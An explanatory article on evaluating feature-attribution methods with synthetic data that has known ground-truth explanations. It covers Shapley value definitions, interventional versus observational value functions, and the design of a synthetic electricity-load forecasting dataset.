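# Testing feature attributions on synthetic data with known ground-truth explanations

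## Forecasting models, feature attributions, and why the correct attribution is usually unknown

A feature attribution assigns each input a number for how much it contributed to a model's prediction. People want attributions because the most accurate machine-learning models are usually too large to read. A developer may suspect that a model relies on the wrong input, or a user may wonder why today's output differs from yesterday's. There are many ways to compute attributions, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) counts 24 algorithms in a single family. Checking whether attributions are right is much harder than computing them, because real data don't include the correct ones. Some researchers therefore use synthetic data. They write a procedure, called the generator, that produces inputs and outcomes, work out from it what the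 attributions should be, and check whether an explanation method recovers them.

### Forecasting electricity load a week ahead

A grid operator needs to know how much electricity its region will use in each hour of the coming week. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) studies this task using hourly records from the German transmission operator TransnetBW. The target, meaning the quantity to forecast, is the electricity load. The models take the past 168 hourly load values (one week) as input and output the next 168. Forecasters call the input period the look-back window and the forecast period the horizon. Each past value is a lag, numbered by how many hours it comes before the hour in question, so the load at the same hour one week earlier is lag 168.

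Load has seasonality, meaning patterns that recur with a fixed period. It falls at night and at weekends and rises in winter. Every input other than the target's own past is a covariate. The six covariates here are hour of day, day of week, month, a flag for public holidays, temperature and precipitation. Lim, Arık and colleagues (2019), in *Temporal Fusion Transformers for Interpretable Multi-horizon Time Series Forecasting*, separate covariates whose future values are already known, such as the calendar, from those that must be measured. Temperature strictly belongs in the second group, but Hertel and colleagues also feed in the recorded weather of the coming week, which assumes a perfect weather forecast. Noise is the part of the target that no input can predict.

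One forecast has 2,184 inputs, counting each hourly value separately. Repeating last week's load ignores nearly all of them and is easy to understand, but it has a root mean squared error of 652 megawatts (MW). Hertel and colleagues train a Transformer, a type of neural network, that reduces the error to 263 MW. However, nobody can tell from its parameters why it predicts a dip on Thursday afternoon.

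### Local and global attributions

Even in a linear model, a feature's contribution depends on the value it is compared with. Suppose the model multiplies temperature by −50 MW per degree and adds the result to the other terms. On a 5 °C day the product is −250 MW, so temperature lowered the forecast by 250 MW compared with a day at 0 °C. If the average temperature is 10 °C, the same day is five degrees colder than average, and temperature raised the forecast by 250 MW compared with an average day. Both figures are arithmetically correct. Chen and colleagues point out that the simple product hides an assumption about the value to compare against, and more complicated models have the same problem.

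The attribution in this example is local, meaning that it concerns one forecast. A global attribution describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Hertel and colleagues compute global attributions by adding up the absolute values of each feature's local attributions over many forecasts and converting the totals to percentages. Using absolute values keeps positive and negative attributions from cancelling, but it loses the direction of the effect. In their explanations of two forecasts from December 2019, the month raises the predicted load in the forecast that starts on the 1st and strongly lowers it in the one that starts on the 17th, a difference that a global percentage doesn't show.

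### Shapley values

The best-known rule for dividing a prediction among its inputs comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953. Chen and colleagues explain it with a company whose profit depends on which employees turn up. An employee's share is the average amount by which profit rises when that person joins, taken over all the groups the person could join. In a forecast the features take the place of the employees. A coalition is a subset of the features treated as known while the others are treated as absent, and the value function *v* assigns an expected prediction to each coalition. The Shapley value of feature *i* is

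$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq D\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|D|-|S|-1)!}{|D|!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr)$$

*D* is the set of all features and |*D*| is their number. The sum runs over every coalition *S* that leaves out feature *i*. The bracket on the right is the marginal contribution of *i*, which is the expected prediction after *i* joins *S* minus the expected prediction before. The fraction is the weight on that contribution. If the features become known one at a time in random order, the weight equals the probability that exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions with one member, and 1/3 for the coalition of both others.

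An invented example with two features shows how the method works. The expected load for some hour is 7,000 MW when neither feature is known. Knowing only that the day is cold raises the expected load to 7,600 MW, knowing only that it is a holiday lowers it to 6,000 MW, and knowing both gives 6,400 MW. If the cold becomes known first, it adds 600 MW and the holiday then subtracts 1,200 MW. If the holiday becomes known first, it subtracts 1,000 MW and the cold then adds only 400 MW, since closed offices need less heating. Each order has weight 1/2, so the cold's attribution is +500 MW and the holiday's is −1,100 MW.

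Four axioms single out this rule, and no other rule satisfies all of them:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the full amount to be shared. In the example they sum to −600 MW, which is 6,400 minus 7,000.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition receive equal attributions.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes the value of any coalition receives zero.
- Additivity: if a value function is the sum of two others, as when a forecast adds the outputs of two models, each feature's attribution is the sum of its attributions in the two.

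*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) brought the rule into wide use in machine learning under the name SHAP. The axioms specify how to divide *v* but not how to define it. A trained load model cannot run without all 2,184 numbers, including temperature. Finding the value of a coalition that lacks temperature therefore requires filling it in with a fixed figure, with temperatures from the records regardless of the season, or with temperatures that fit the month and whatever else is known. The second option gives interventional Shapley values, and the third gives observational ones. They can differ for the same model and the same forecast, and what counts as a true attribution depends largely on this choice.

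### The explanation methods in brief

Exact Shapley values require evaluating every coalition of features, and *n* features have 2ⁿ coalitions, so most software estimates the values. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, runs the model on a selection of coalitions, fills in absent features from background data, and fits a weighted linear regression whose coefficients are the estimates. PermutationSHAP adds the features one by one in random orders and averages the change in the model's output from adding each feature. Hertel and colleagues calculate that one explanation of the load forecast would take 4,368,000 model calls with ten orders, each run forwards and backwards, and 100 background samples. WindowSHAP reduces the number of features by treating a whole stretch of time as one feature. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Economic Time Series* (2025) notes that this can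 also separate a gradual decline over a year from a shock last week. Hertel and colleagues use a variant with one window per past day and one per covariate, which reduces the input to 13 features and the explanation to 26,000 calls.

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), also fits a simple model to the complicated one. It randomly alters the input many times, records the outputs, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the versions closest to the original.

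Other methods use the model's gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes as each input changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied the gradient method to image classifiers. The method fails where the output has levelled off. If the output rises with an input until the input reaches 1 and then stays constant, the gradient at 2 is zero, although the input affected the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) used this case to motivate integrated gradients. This method averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input to the actual one, then multiplies each input's average gradient by that input's change from the baseline, so that the attributions add up to the change in output.

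RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) hides random parts of an input, an image in the paper, and scores each part by the model's average output when that part is visible. The Temporal Fusion Transformer of Lim and colleagues needs no separate attribution method, because the network itself computes a weight for each variable at each time step. On a dataset of 370 electricity customers, the hour of day had a larger weight than past consumption. However, the weights don't show whether a variable raises or lowers the forecast.

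These methods can disagree even when the function is known. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of the minimum of two inputs, which rises from 0 to 1 when the inputs change from a baseline of (0, 0) to (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole rise to the first input, because it is smaller and so limits the output. Shapley values assign half to each input, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective, so an attribution can be called correct here only under a stated definition.

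### No answer key in real data

Even with a definition of a correct attribution, the TransnetBW records can't be used to check one. They contain the load for every past hour, which is enough to check a forecast, but not how many megawatts were due to the cold. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) describes explanation as an inherently unsupervised problem, meaning that the training data never include the correct explanation.

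Hertel and colleagues trained a second load-forecasting Transformer, called SHAPformer, to forecast from incomplete inputs, so that it can evaluate a coalition directly. Its error is 266 MW, almost the same as the ordinary Transformer's 263 MW. Its explanations rank past load as the most important input. PermutationSHAP and WindowSHAP, applied to the ordinary Transformer, put much less weight on past load and more on the hour and the day of the week. The two networks may work differently, since last week's load and the calendar contain much of the same information. It may also be that one of the explanations is wrong, and the load records can't be used to tell which is the case.

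Researchers usually use one of two substitutes. The first is a perturbation metric, which scores an attribution by how far the prediction changes when highly ranked inputs are altered. Petsiuk and colleagues defined two that remain standard, deletion and insertion. Deletion removes the highest-ranked parts of an image first, and a steep fall in the model's confidence is a good sign. Insertion starts from a blurred image and restores the parts in the same order. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) adapts both to grocery sales and finds, over 30 series, that its attributions beat a random ordering decisively, although a mediocre attribution could beat a random ordering too.

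Comparisons between methods are less reliable. *NVExplain* (2026) replaces the top-ranked lags with their average and counts how often the forecast changes enough to pass. On the ETTh1 dataset, TimeSHAP, a version of KernelSHAP for time series, passes 99.1% of the time and integrated gradients 83.8%. On the ILI dataset, integrated gradients scores higher, at 76.1% to TimeSHAP's 44.4%. The scores alone don't show whether a method suits one dataset better or the metric behaves differently on the two.

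Part of the trouble is that the tester has to choose the alterations. Akter et al. (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, list the replacement values, the regions and the order of removal among the choices that can change the outcome. A metric called infidelity makes the dependence explicit. It is the average squared gap between the change in output that an attribution predicts and the change that occurs:

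$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi,f,x)=\mathbb{E}_{I\sim\mu_I}\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi-(f(x)-f(x-I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here *f* is the model, *x* the input, φ the attribution and *I* a random alteration drawn from a distribution μ that the tester picks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that, once μ is fixed, the attribution with the lowest infidelity is the solution to a least-squares problem. The tester's choice of μ therefore determines which attribution scores best.

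Altering inputs can also create unrealistic data, such as Hertel and colleagues' examples of a Monday midnight followed by a Friday noon, or 30 °C in winter. A network's output may change sharply simply because its training data contained nothing similar. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they could not think of an empirical test that separated such artefacts from a bad model or a bad attribution method. Haufe and colleagues also object that perturbation metrics count suppressor variables as important. A suppressor variable is unrelated to the target but helps to cancel noise in another input, so removing it makes predictions worse.

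In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) planted a single pattern in each of many noisy series and trained two types of network to tell two classes of series apart. They then scored three attribution methods both by perturbation and by whether high attributions fell on the planted pattern. The two scores correlated only weakly and often disagreed about which class had the better explanations. Perturbation scores therefore can't substitute for scores based on the planted pattern, although this doesn't prove them wrong, because a network may use only part of a pattern.

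The second substitute is expert judgement, which has had real successes. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a text classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which anyone could see have nothing to do with either topic. But an expert judges whether an explanation is plausible, and a model need not work the way an expert would. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a network that detects cows by the grass around them. An explanation that highlights the grass would be correct, even though it looks wrong. Haufe and colleagues note that experts may also reject a correct explanation because the model has picked up a pattern nobody knows about yet.

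Expertise helps even less in the load case. Hertel and colleagues consider it reasonable for a model to rely on past load or on the calendar, so a grid engineer could accept a ranking that puts either one first. They also found an unexpected pattern in December, when the model seemed to treat low load as normal and working days as the exception. Their explanation, the long holiday season, is plausible and may be right, but people can easily find reasons for a pattern after seeing it.

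### The synthetic test in four steps

If nobody knows how the data arose, researchers can test feature attributions on data they generate themselves.

1. Generate. The researcher writes a generator, for instance a daily load curve that shrinks at weekends and on holidays, plus noise, and produces many samples from it. It can include covariates with no effect at all.
2. Derive the truth. From the generator and a stated definition, the researcher calculates the ground-truth attribution for each sample. Some tests settle for less. The software package that Baer (2026), in *xaitimesynth*, describes records only where in each series the planted pattern lies.
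3. Train and explain. A forecasting model learns from the samples without access to the generator, and the explanation method under test produces attributions for its predictions.
4. Compare. A score measures how far the attributions lie from the truth.

The third step assumes that the trained model has learned what the generator does. The comparison is fair only if this is true, because the ground truth comes from the generator while the explanation describes the model. Researchers commonly argue that a highly accurate model must be using the planted signal, because the data contain nothing else it could use. Baer warns that this argument fails when the generator leaves an accidental clue, such as a difference in overall variability between two classes, which a model can use instead.

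## What a true attribution can mean

A generator and a model trained on its data can have different attributions. Suppose the generator calculates the load from the temperature and never uses the month, while the model relies on the month and ignores the temperature, which makes its predictions less accurate. Temperature then has a large attribution in the generator and an attribution of zero in the model. Both attributions are correct, so a benchmark's designer has to specify which one is the ground truth.

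### The generator and the trained model

An attribution of the generator explains why the load was high on Thursday, while an attribution of the model explains why the forecast was high. A scientist who studies electricity demand wants to explain the load and would be willing to swap one accurate model for another. A developer looking for a fault wants to explain this particular forecast, including any mistakes behind it.

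In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) make the same distinction and define a true attribution by the model's behavior. They count an input as important if it influences the prediction, even if that influence comes from a spurious correlation the model has learned. They measure the influence by removing one part of a synthetic input at a time and recording the change in the model's output.

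Attributions for the same object can still differ by method. In the earlier example of a cold holiday, removing one feature at a time from the full forecast attributes +400 MW to the cold and −1,200 MW to the holiday, whereas the Shapley values were +500 MW and −1,100 MW.

An attribution also doesn't necessarily measure a causal effect in the world, such as how much the load would rise if the region became colder. *FADO* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate causal effects, points out that interventional and observational Shapley values both explain the fitted model, and that neither identifies the process that generated the data. Shapley methods that do target this process require a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. Whoever writes the generator has this graph, but a method under test usually doesn't.

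### Two ways to fill in absent features

Shapley values need a rule for absent features, whichever object they describe. Let *f* be the function to explain, either the trained model or the generator's formula without its noise. For a coalition *S*, write *x* with subscript *S* for the actual values of the known features, and a capital *X* with a barred *S* for random values of the absent ones. The interventional value function averages over the absent features without regard to the known ones:

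$$v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The observational value function averages only over values that occur together with the known ones:

$$v_{\text{obs}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

Many papers call these the marginal and conditional value functions. They agree if the features are independent but usually differ if the features are correlated.

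*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares the interventional and observational rules on the linear function *f* = x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃ at the point (1, 1, 1). Each input has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let x₂ and x₃ have a correlation of 0.8, and let x₁ be independent of both. If only x₂ = 1 is known, the interventional rule leaves x₃ at its average of 0, so the expected output is 2. The observational rule uses the correlation to raise the expected value of x₃ to 0.8, so the expected output is 2 + 3 × 0.8 = 4.4.

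| Known features | Interventional value | Observational value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x₂ | 2 | 4.4 |
| x₃ | 3 | 4.6 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 5 | 5 |

Knowing x₁ as well adds 1 to every row, so its attribution is 1 under either rule. Under the interventional rule, x₂ adds 2 whether it joins before or after x₃. Under the observational rule, it adds 4.4 if it joins before x₃ but only 0.4 if it joins after, which averages to 2.4. The same calculation gives 2.6 for x₃. The interventional attributions are therefore 1, 2 and 3, and the observational attributions are 1, 2.4 and 2.6. Both sets add up to the output of 6.

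For any linear function, the interventional value of a feature is its coefficient times its distance from its mean, regardless of how the features are correlated. The observational values of x₂ and x₃ move closer together as their correlation grows, and for this input both approach 2.5.

If *f* = x₁ and the function ignores a second input x₂ that has correlation ρ with x₁, the interventional values at the point (1, 1) are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Observationally, learning x₂ before x₁ raises the expected output from 0 to ρ, and learning it after x₁ adds nothing. The observational value of x₂ is the average of these two changes, ρ/2, so with a correlation of 0.8 the values are 0.4 for x₂ and 0.6 for x₁. At the point (0, 1), the output equals its average, but the observational values are +0.4 for x₂ and −0.4 for x₁.

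### Credit for inputs the model doesn't use

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether 0.4 is a correct attribution for x₂. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the observational value function. This is hard to compute, so KernelSHAP draws the absent features from background data without regard to the known ones, which in practice gives interventional values. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) treated this shortcut as an error and developed better estimates of the observational values. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) replied that the error was in the definition and that the shortcut was correct.

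Their argument treats the model as a machine whose inputs cause its output. To measure the effect of some inputs, an experimenter sets them to chosen values and leaves the others alone. The usual notation for such an intervention is *do*, and Janzing and colleagues derive

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is the interventional value function. The intervention changes only the model's inputs. Setting the temperature to 5 °C in a load model, for example, doesn't affect how much heating people use. One can evaluate the formula without knowing how temperature, month and load affect one another in the world.

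Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reach a similar conclusion from the Dummy axiom. Observational Shapley values satisfy this axiom for the value function *v*, but a user naturally takes it to mean that a feature the model *f* ignores gets zero attribution. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of the ten available features, and the other seven also received nonzero observational values. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it uses a forbidden feature.

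The opposing argument is that a model can depend on information it never receives directly. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, mention redlining, where a lender discriminates by neighbourhood and so, in effect, by race. Chen and colleagues give a medical example with survey data on 25,535 Americans. Their linear model uses age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. Body mass index isn't an input, so its interventional value is zero, but its observational value is nonzero because it correlates with the inputs. Chen and colleagues see this as a way to detect hidden bias. However, x₂ would get the same 0.4 whether x₁ was a proxy for it or a legitimate input that happened to correlate with it.

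### Inputs that cannot occur

Interventional values give unused inputs no credit, but they depend on the model's output for input combinations that may be impossible. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with inputs x₁, x₂ and their product x₃. The interventional rule fills in values from other records, so x₃ can differ from the product of x₁ and x₂. The model has learned nothing about such inputs, so its output for them is arbitrary but still affects the explanation.

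The problem is clearest when two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal. One model might output x₁, another x₂, and a third their average. All three give the same forecast for every input that can occur. If the inputs have mean 0, the interventional values at (1, 1) are (1, 0) for the model that uses x₁, (0, 1) for the one that uses x₂, and (½, ½) for the average. The observational values are (½, ½) for all three. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) shows that models that agree on the data always have the same observational values. If a benchmark's generator uses x₁ and its ground truth is interventional, a perfectly accurate model that uses x₂ will fail the benchmark even when the explanation of that model is correct.

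Frye and colleagues also show how someone could exploit the problem. They trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty on dependence on sex. The altered network made the same prediction as the original for 98.5% of the data, but the global interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the observational values remained similar. The zero is correct because changing the sex input no longer changes the output, but it is of little use to an auditor who wants to know whether the predictions still favour one sex.

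Frye and colleagues ran a test with a known answer on 10,000 synthetic points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, every feature is a noisy reading of one hidden value, which is 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features follow the opposite value. An isolation forest, which detects outliers with decision trees, classified every point correctly. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation of an outlier as wrong unless those five features had the five largest attributions. A quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong with the least noise and two thirds with the most, while the observational error rate was much lower. The interventional method fills in features without regard to the known ones, which mixes zeros with ones and creates new outliers. They call its explanations unambiguously incorrect. But these points are outliers because they break a correlation,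 so a method that breaks correlations was bound to struggle.

Observational values have another attraction for anyone who cares about the generator. If a model has learned the true expected target *Y* for every input, so that *f*(*X*) equals the expected value of *Y* given *X*, then averaging over the absent features gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[Y\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

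The right-hand side no longer contains the model, so the observational values of a perfect model depend only on the data distribution. Frye and colleagues derive the equivalent result for class probabilities and check it on survey data. Their random forest predicts LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They also train a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and calculate Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. These values agree with the observational values of the original forest.

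The drawback of the observational rule is that it requires the distribution of the absent features for every possible coalition. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if an analyst takes these distributions straight from the records and every value in a row is unique, all features get equal credit regardless of the model, because knowing any one feature singles out that row. Someone who writes a generator knows the distributions and can avoid this, but explanation methods still have to estimate them. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a compromise that multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that impossible inputs contribute nothing. The resulting attributions don't add up to a difference between two predictions, which makes them hard to interpret as megawatts.

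### Loan applicants and leukaemia genes

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between interventional and observational value functions a catch-22. Chen and colleagues disagree, arguing that each suits a different purpose, and they ran one experiment for each. They call interventional values "true to the model" because they credit only inputs the model uses, and observational values "true to the data" because they spread credit among features that carry the same information.

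The loan experiment concerns applicants who want a model to rate them as less risky. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on records from the lending site LendingClub to predict whether a borrower would default. They ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by observational Shapley values. For each ranking, they replaced up to ten features, in order, with their average values and tracked the predicted log-odds of default. The log-odds fell far more with the interventional ranking than with the observational one.

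This result was almost guaranteed, because the log-odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the inputs, and setting an input to its mean removes exactly its interventional value. The experiment therefore illustrates the definition more than it tests it. It does show that applicants who follow observational rankings can end up working on features that make no difference to the decision. The results may not carry over to real applicants, since someone who raised their income would probably change other features too.

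The gene experiment uses semi-synthetic data. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, picked 40 genes at random, and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and ranked the genes twice by average absolute Shapley value. Both rankings found the 40 genes better than chance, and the observational ranking found more of them at every position in the list.

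The likely reason is that Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, including some that matter. Observational values return some credit to the dropped genes, though they also credit irrelevant genes in the same group. If the values had explained the simulated formula instead of the Lasso model, the interventional values would have been zero for all 960 irrelevant genes and would have identified the 40 relevant ones perfectly, while the observational values would still have credited irrelevant genes. The observational advantage therefore came from the difference between the Lasso model and the simulated formula, and an attribution can be true to the data without recovering that formula.

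Chen and colleagues found more of the 40 genes with interventional values when they replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, a regression that shares weight among correlated inputs. This worked about as well as using observational values with Lasso, and it took seconds instead of six hours.

*Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (Hancox-Li and Kumar, 2021) argues against universal benchmarks for explanations because people use explanations for such different purposes. That is a good reason not to call one method the best overall, but a benchmark can still test whether a method answers one specified question.

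### What a benchmark has to declare

The true attributions in a benchmark are well defined only if its makers state the object explained, the value function, the feature grouping and the reference point. The reporting checklist in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes all four. Leaving one out can reverse a result, as two simulations from 2019 show. Aas and colleagues fitted a linear model to three normally distributed features and took the observational values as the truth. Once the correlation between the features exceeded 0.05, KernelSHAP had larger errors than every alternative they tried. Janzing and colleagues also explained linear functions of normally distributed features, but took the interventional value as the truth, which is each coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. They found KernelSHAP more accurate than the software of Aas and colleagues. Both groups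 calculated correctly, but each method was more accurate when the truth was defined as the value it was built to estimate.

"SHAP" can refer to either value function, so naming the method isn't enough. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used SHAP software use the interventional one by default, but *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the observational one as standard. Some interventional methods draw all the absent features from the same record, which preserves the correlations among them, while others draw each one separately. For the product of two standard normal inputs with correlation 0.8, the expected output with both absent is 0.8 if they come from the same record and 0 if they are drawn separately. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that analysts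 found separate draws the clearest, although these produce even more unrealistic inputs.

A global benchmark may define its value function by predictive accuracy instead of by the prediction itself. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes three such measures, which give different values for the unused input x₂ when *f* = x₁. If the two inputs have a correlation of 0.8, x₂ alone explains 64% of the variance in the output, which is its marginal importance. Its conditional importance is zero because it explains nothing more once x₁ is known. Its Shapley importance is the average of the two, 32%.

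Feature grouping matters because adding a duplicate feature can change the attributions of the others. Kumar and colleagues prove this for observational values. In the cold holiday example, suppose the data also contain an "offices closed" flag that always equals the holiday flag. The weather, the holiday and the forecast stay the same, but the cold's attribution falls from +500 MW to +467 MW. Each flag gets −533 MW, for a total of −1,067 MW, compared with −1,100 MW when the holiday flag was alone. Designers of a forecasting benchmark face the same problem when they must treat 168 lags either as separate features or as one.

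Two features that have the same value and affect the output in the same way can get different attributions, depending on the reference point. Sundararajan and Najmi consider the sum of two independent features that each take the value 1 or 2. If one is 2 in 90% of cases and the other in 10%, their attributions at the point (2, 2) are 0.1 and 0.9, because each is measured from its own average. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a violation of symmetry, while Janzing and colleagues find it sensible that the more unusual value gets more credit. Changing the reference point can also reverse an attribution's sign, as in the earlier example of the 5 °C day.

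## Designing a synthetic forecasting dataset

A synthetic test can reveal a mistake only if its data allow a method to make it. If every input affects the target, for example, the test can't catch a method that credits irrelevant inputs. Hertel and colleagues built a generator for synthetic electricity load data that includes irrelevant inputs, interactions, redundant inputs and one very weak effect. They published the dataset so others can test explanation methods on it.

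### The load generator step by step

The dataset has 120,000 samples: 100,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Each sample covers two weeks of hourly values. A model receives the load for the first week and the covariates for both weeks, and it forecasts the load for the second week. The units are arbitrary, and the load can be negative. The recipe for one sample is:

1. Calendar: draw a month, a starting weekday and a starting hour, with every value equally likely.
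2. Level: draw a base load between −0.5 and 0.5, then add 0.1 × sin(2π × month/12), which is highest in March and lowest in September.
3. Workday curve: draw a daily curve of 24 values with a random size and shape, then add random deviations with a standard deviation of 0.1.
4. Weekend: multiply the workday curve by a random factor between 0.5 and 0.9 to get the Saturday curve. Use a smaller factor, but at least 0.2, for Sunday. Add new random deviations to both.
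5. Holidays: make each day a holiday with a probability of 10%, and use the Sunday curve on holidays.
6. Temperature: start from a random value between −0.5 and 0.5 and change it every hour by a random step with a standard deviation of 0.02. Multiply the load by 0.5 + 0.5 × temperature.
7. Noise: add a random value with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each hour's load.

Together, the steps give the load in hour *t* as

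$$y_t=\Bigl(b+0.1\sin\frac{2\pi\cdot\text{month}}{12}+c_t\Bigr)(0.5+0.5\,m_t)+\varepsilon_t$$

Here *b* is the base load, *c* is the value of that day's curve at that hour, *m* is the temperature and ε is the noise. The covariates are the hour, the weekday, the month, a holiday flag, the temperature and two random series unrelated to the load.

Hertel and colleagues call *m* "temperature" in some places and "multiplier" in others. "Multiplier" fits better, because a higher *m* always stretches the daily curve, whereas real demand for heating rises when the temperature falls. The recipe lets the random walk take *m* below −1, which makes the bracket negative and turns the curve upside down. This happens by the last hour in a little over 1% of samples.

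Hertel and colleagues describe the workday curve as a half-sine shape, with low load at night and high load during the day. Two smaller waves with random weights make the peak earlier or later and change its height. The printed formula for the curve is unclear, because its main term doesn't repeat every 24 hours if *h* is the hour of the day.

### What each ingredient can expose

The two random covariates provide the simplest check. They are independent of the load and of all other inputs, so their attributions in the generator are zero under both the interventional and the observational rule. A researcher can therefore use them without first deciding which rule is right. If a method assigns them substantial attributions, either the method is wrong or the model has learned an accidental pattern from its training data.

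The multiplier tests interactions. The daily curve is positive during the day and negative at night, so a higher multiplier usually raises the daytime load and lowers the night-time load. A linear regression can't capture this effect because it gives the multiplier a single coefficient and only adds the effects of its inputs. Hertel and colleagues report that it has a root mean squared error of 0.149 on this dataset, barely better than the 0.152 from repeating last week's load. A Transformer reaches 0.059, close to the minimum of 0.05 set by the noise.

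These errors also show that the covariates matter. If only the noise changed from one week to the next, repeating last week's load would have an error of about 0.07, which is 0.05 times the square root of 2. The actual error is twice as large, mainly because holidays fall on different days and the multiplier drifts. Anyone designing a forecasting test can do the same calculation to check whether repeating the past is already nearly optimal. If it is, a model gains little accuracy by learning what the covariates do, and its explanations will reveal little about them.

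The effect of a holiday depends on both the weekday and the hour, because a holiday uses the Sunday curve. On average, the Saturday curve is 70% of the size of the workday curve, and the Sunday curve is 45%. A holiday therefore flattens the curve a lot on a Tuesday, less on a Saturday and not at all on a Sunday. This flattening lowers the load during the day and raises it at night. A method that always gives the holiday flag the same attribution will be wrong on most days, even if its global ranking of the inputs looks right.

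The model needs the past load because it isn't given the base load, the shape of the daily curve or the weekend factors. These differ between samples but stay the same for both weeks of a sample, so the model has to infer them from the first week. If Hertel and colleagues had used one daily curve for all samples, a model could have learned it once and forecast mostly from the calendar. The test would then have provided little evidence about attributions for lags, which are central to real forecasting.

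Some of the calendar information is redundant. The weekday changes at midnight, so a model given the whole weekday series can infer the hour without the hour input. If the sample contains a holiday, its start and end also reveal the hour. The starting hour is random because if every sample began at midnight, a value's position in the series would reveal its hour too. This redundancy tests how a method divides credit among inputs, and the right division again depends on the value function.

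The month has a weak effect on the load. Its sine wave has an amplitude of 0.1, but the multiplication halves that on average, so even in March or September the month typically changes the load by only 0.05, the same as the standard deviation of the noise. Hertel and colleagues say this is probably why their method underestimates the month's importance.

The month may also receive a low attribution because it is redundant. Its effect and the base load are both constant within a sample, so a model can infer their sum from the past load. The month then adds almost no information, and a model that ignored it would forecast nearly as well. A low attribution for the month could therefore describe the model correctly. Raising the amplitude from 0.1 to 0.5 would help separate the two explanations, because the noise would no longer hide the effect but the month would still be redundant. Another option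 would be to apply the month's effect only in the second week, which would force the model to use the month.

### What the generator leaves out

The generator has no trend, so apart from differences between workdays, weekends and holidays, each past day is about as informative as any other. The dataset therefore can't be used to test whether a method correctly gives more credit to recent values when the load is rising. The noise is also independent from hour to hour. In real data, a load that is unexpectedly high at 9 o'clock is often still high at 10, which makes the most recent lags especially useful.

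The relationships also never change, so the training and test samples follow the same rules. In a real region that keeps installing electric heating, the load would respond more strongly to cold each year. A model trained on older data would underestimate the effect of cold, and its attributions would increasingly differ from the load's true attributions.

The dataset has no hidden causes beyond the noise and the fixed properties of each sample. In a real region, a large factory might close for a week without any covariate recording it. Worse, a hidden cause can affect both a covariate and the load. For example, a big public event might keep people away from home and raise the traffic count that a model uses as an input. The model may then learn to use traffic, although reducing traffic wouldn't change the load. The dataset can't show how explanation methods handle such cases.

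The covariates for the second week are always exact. A real temperature forecast gets less reliable with each day, so a good model should rely on it less for day seven than for day one, even though the load responds to the actual temperature equally on both days. The designer of a benchmark with imperfect forecasts would have to specify whether the ground truth concerns the forecast temperature or the actual one.

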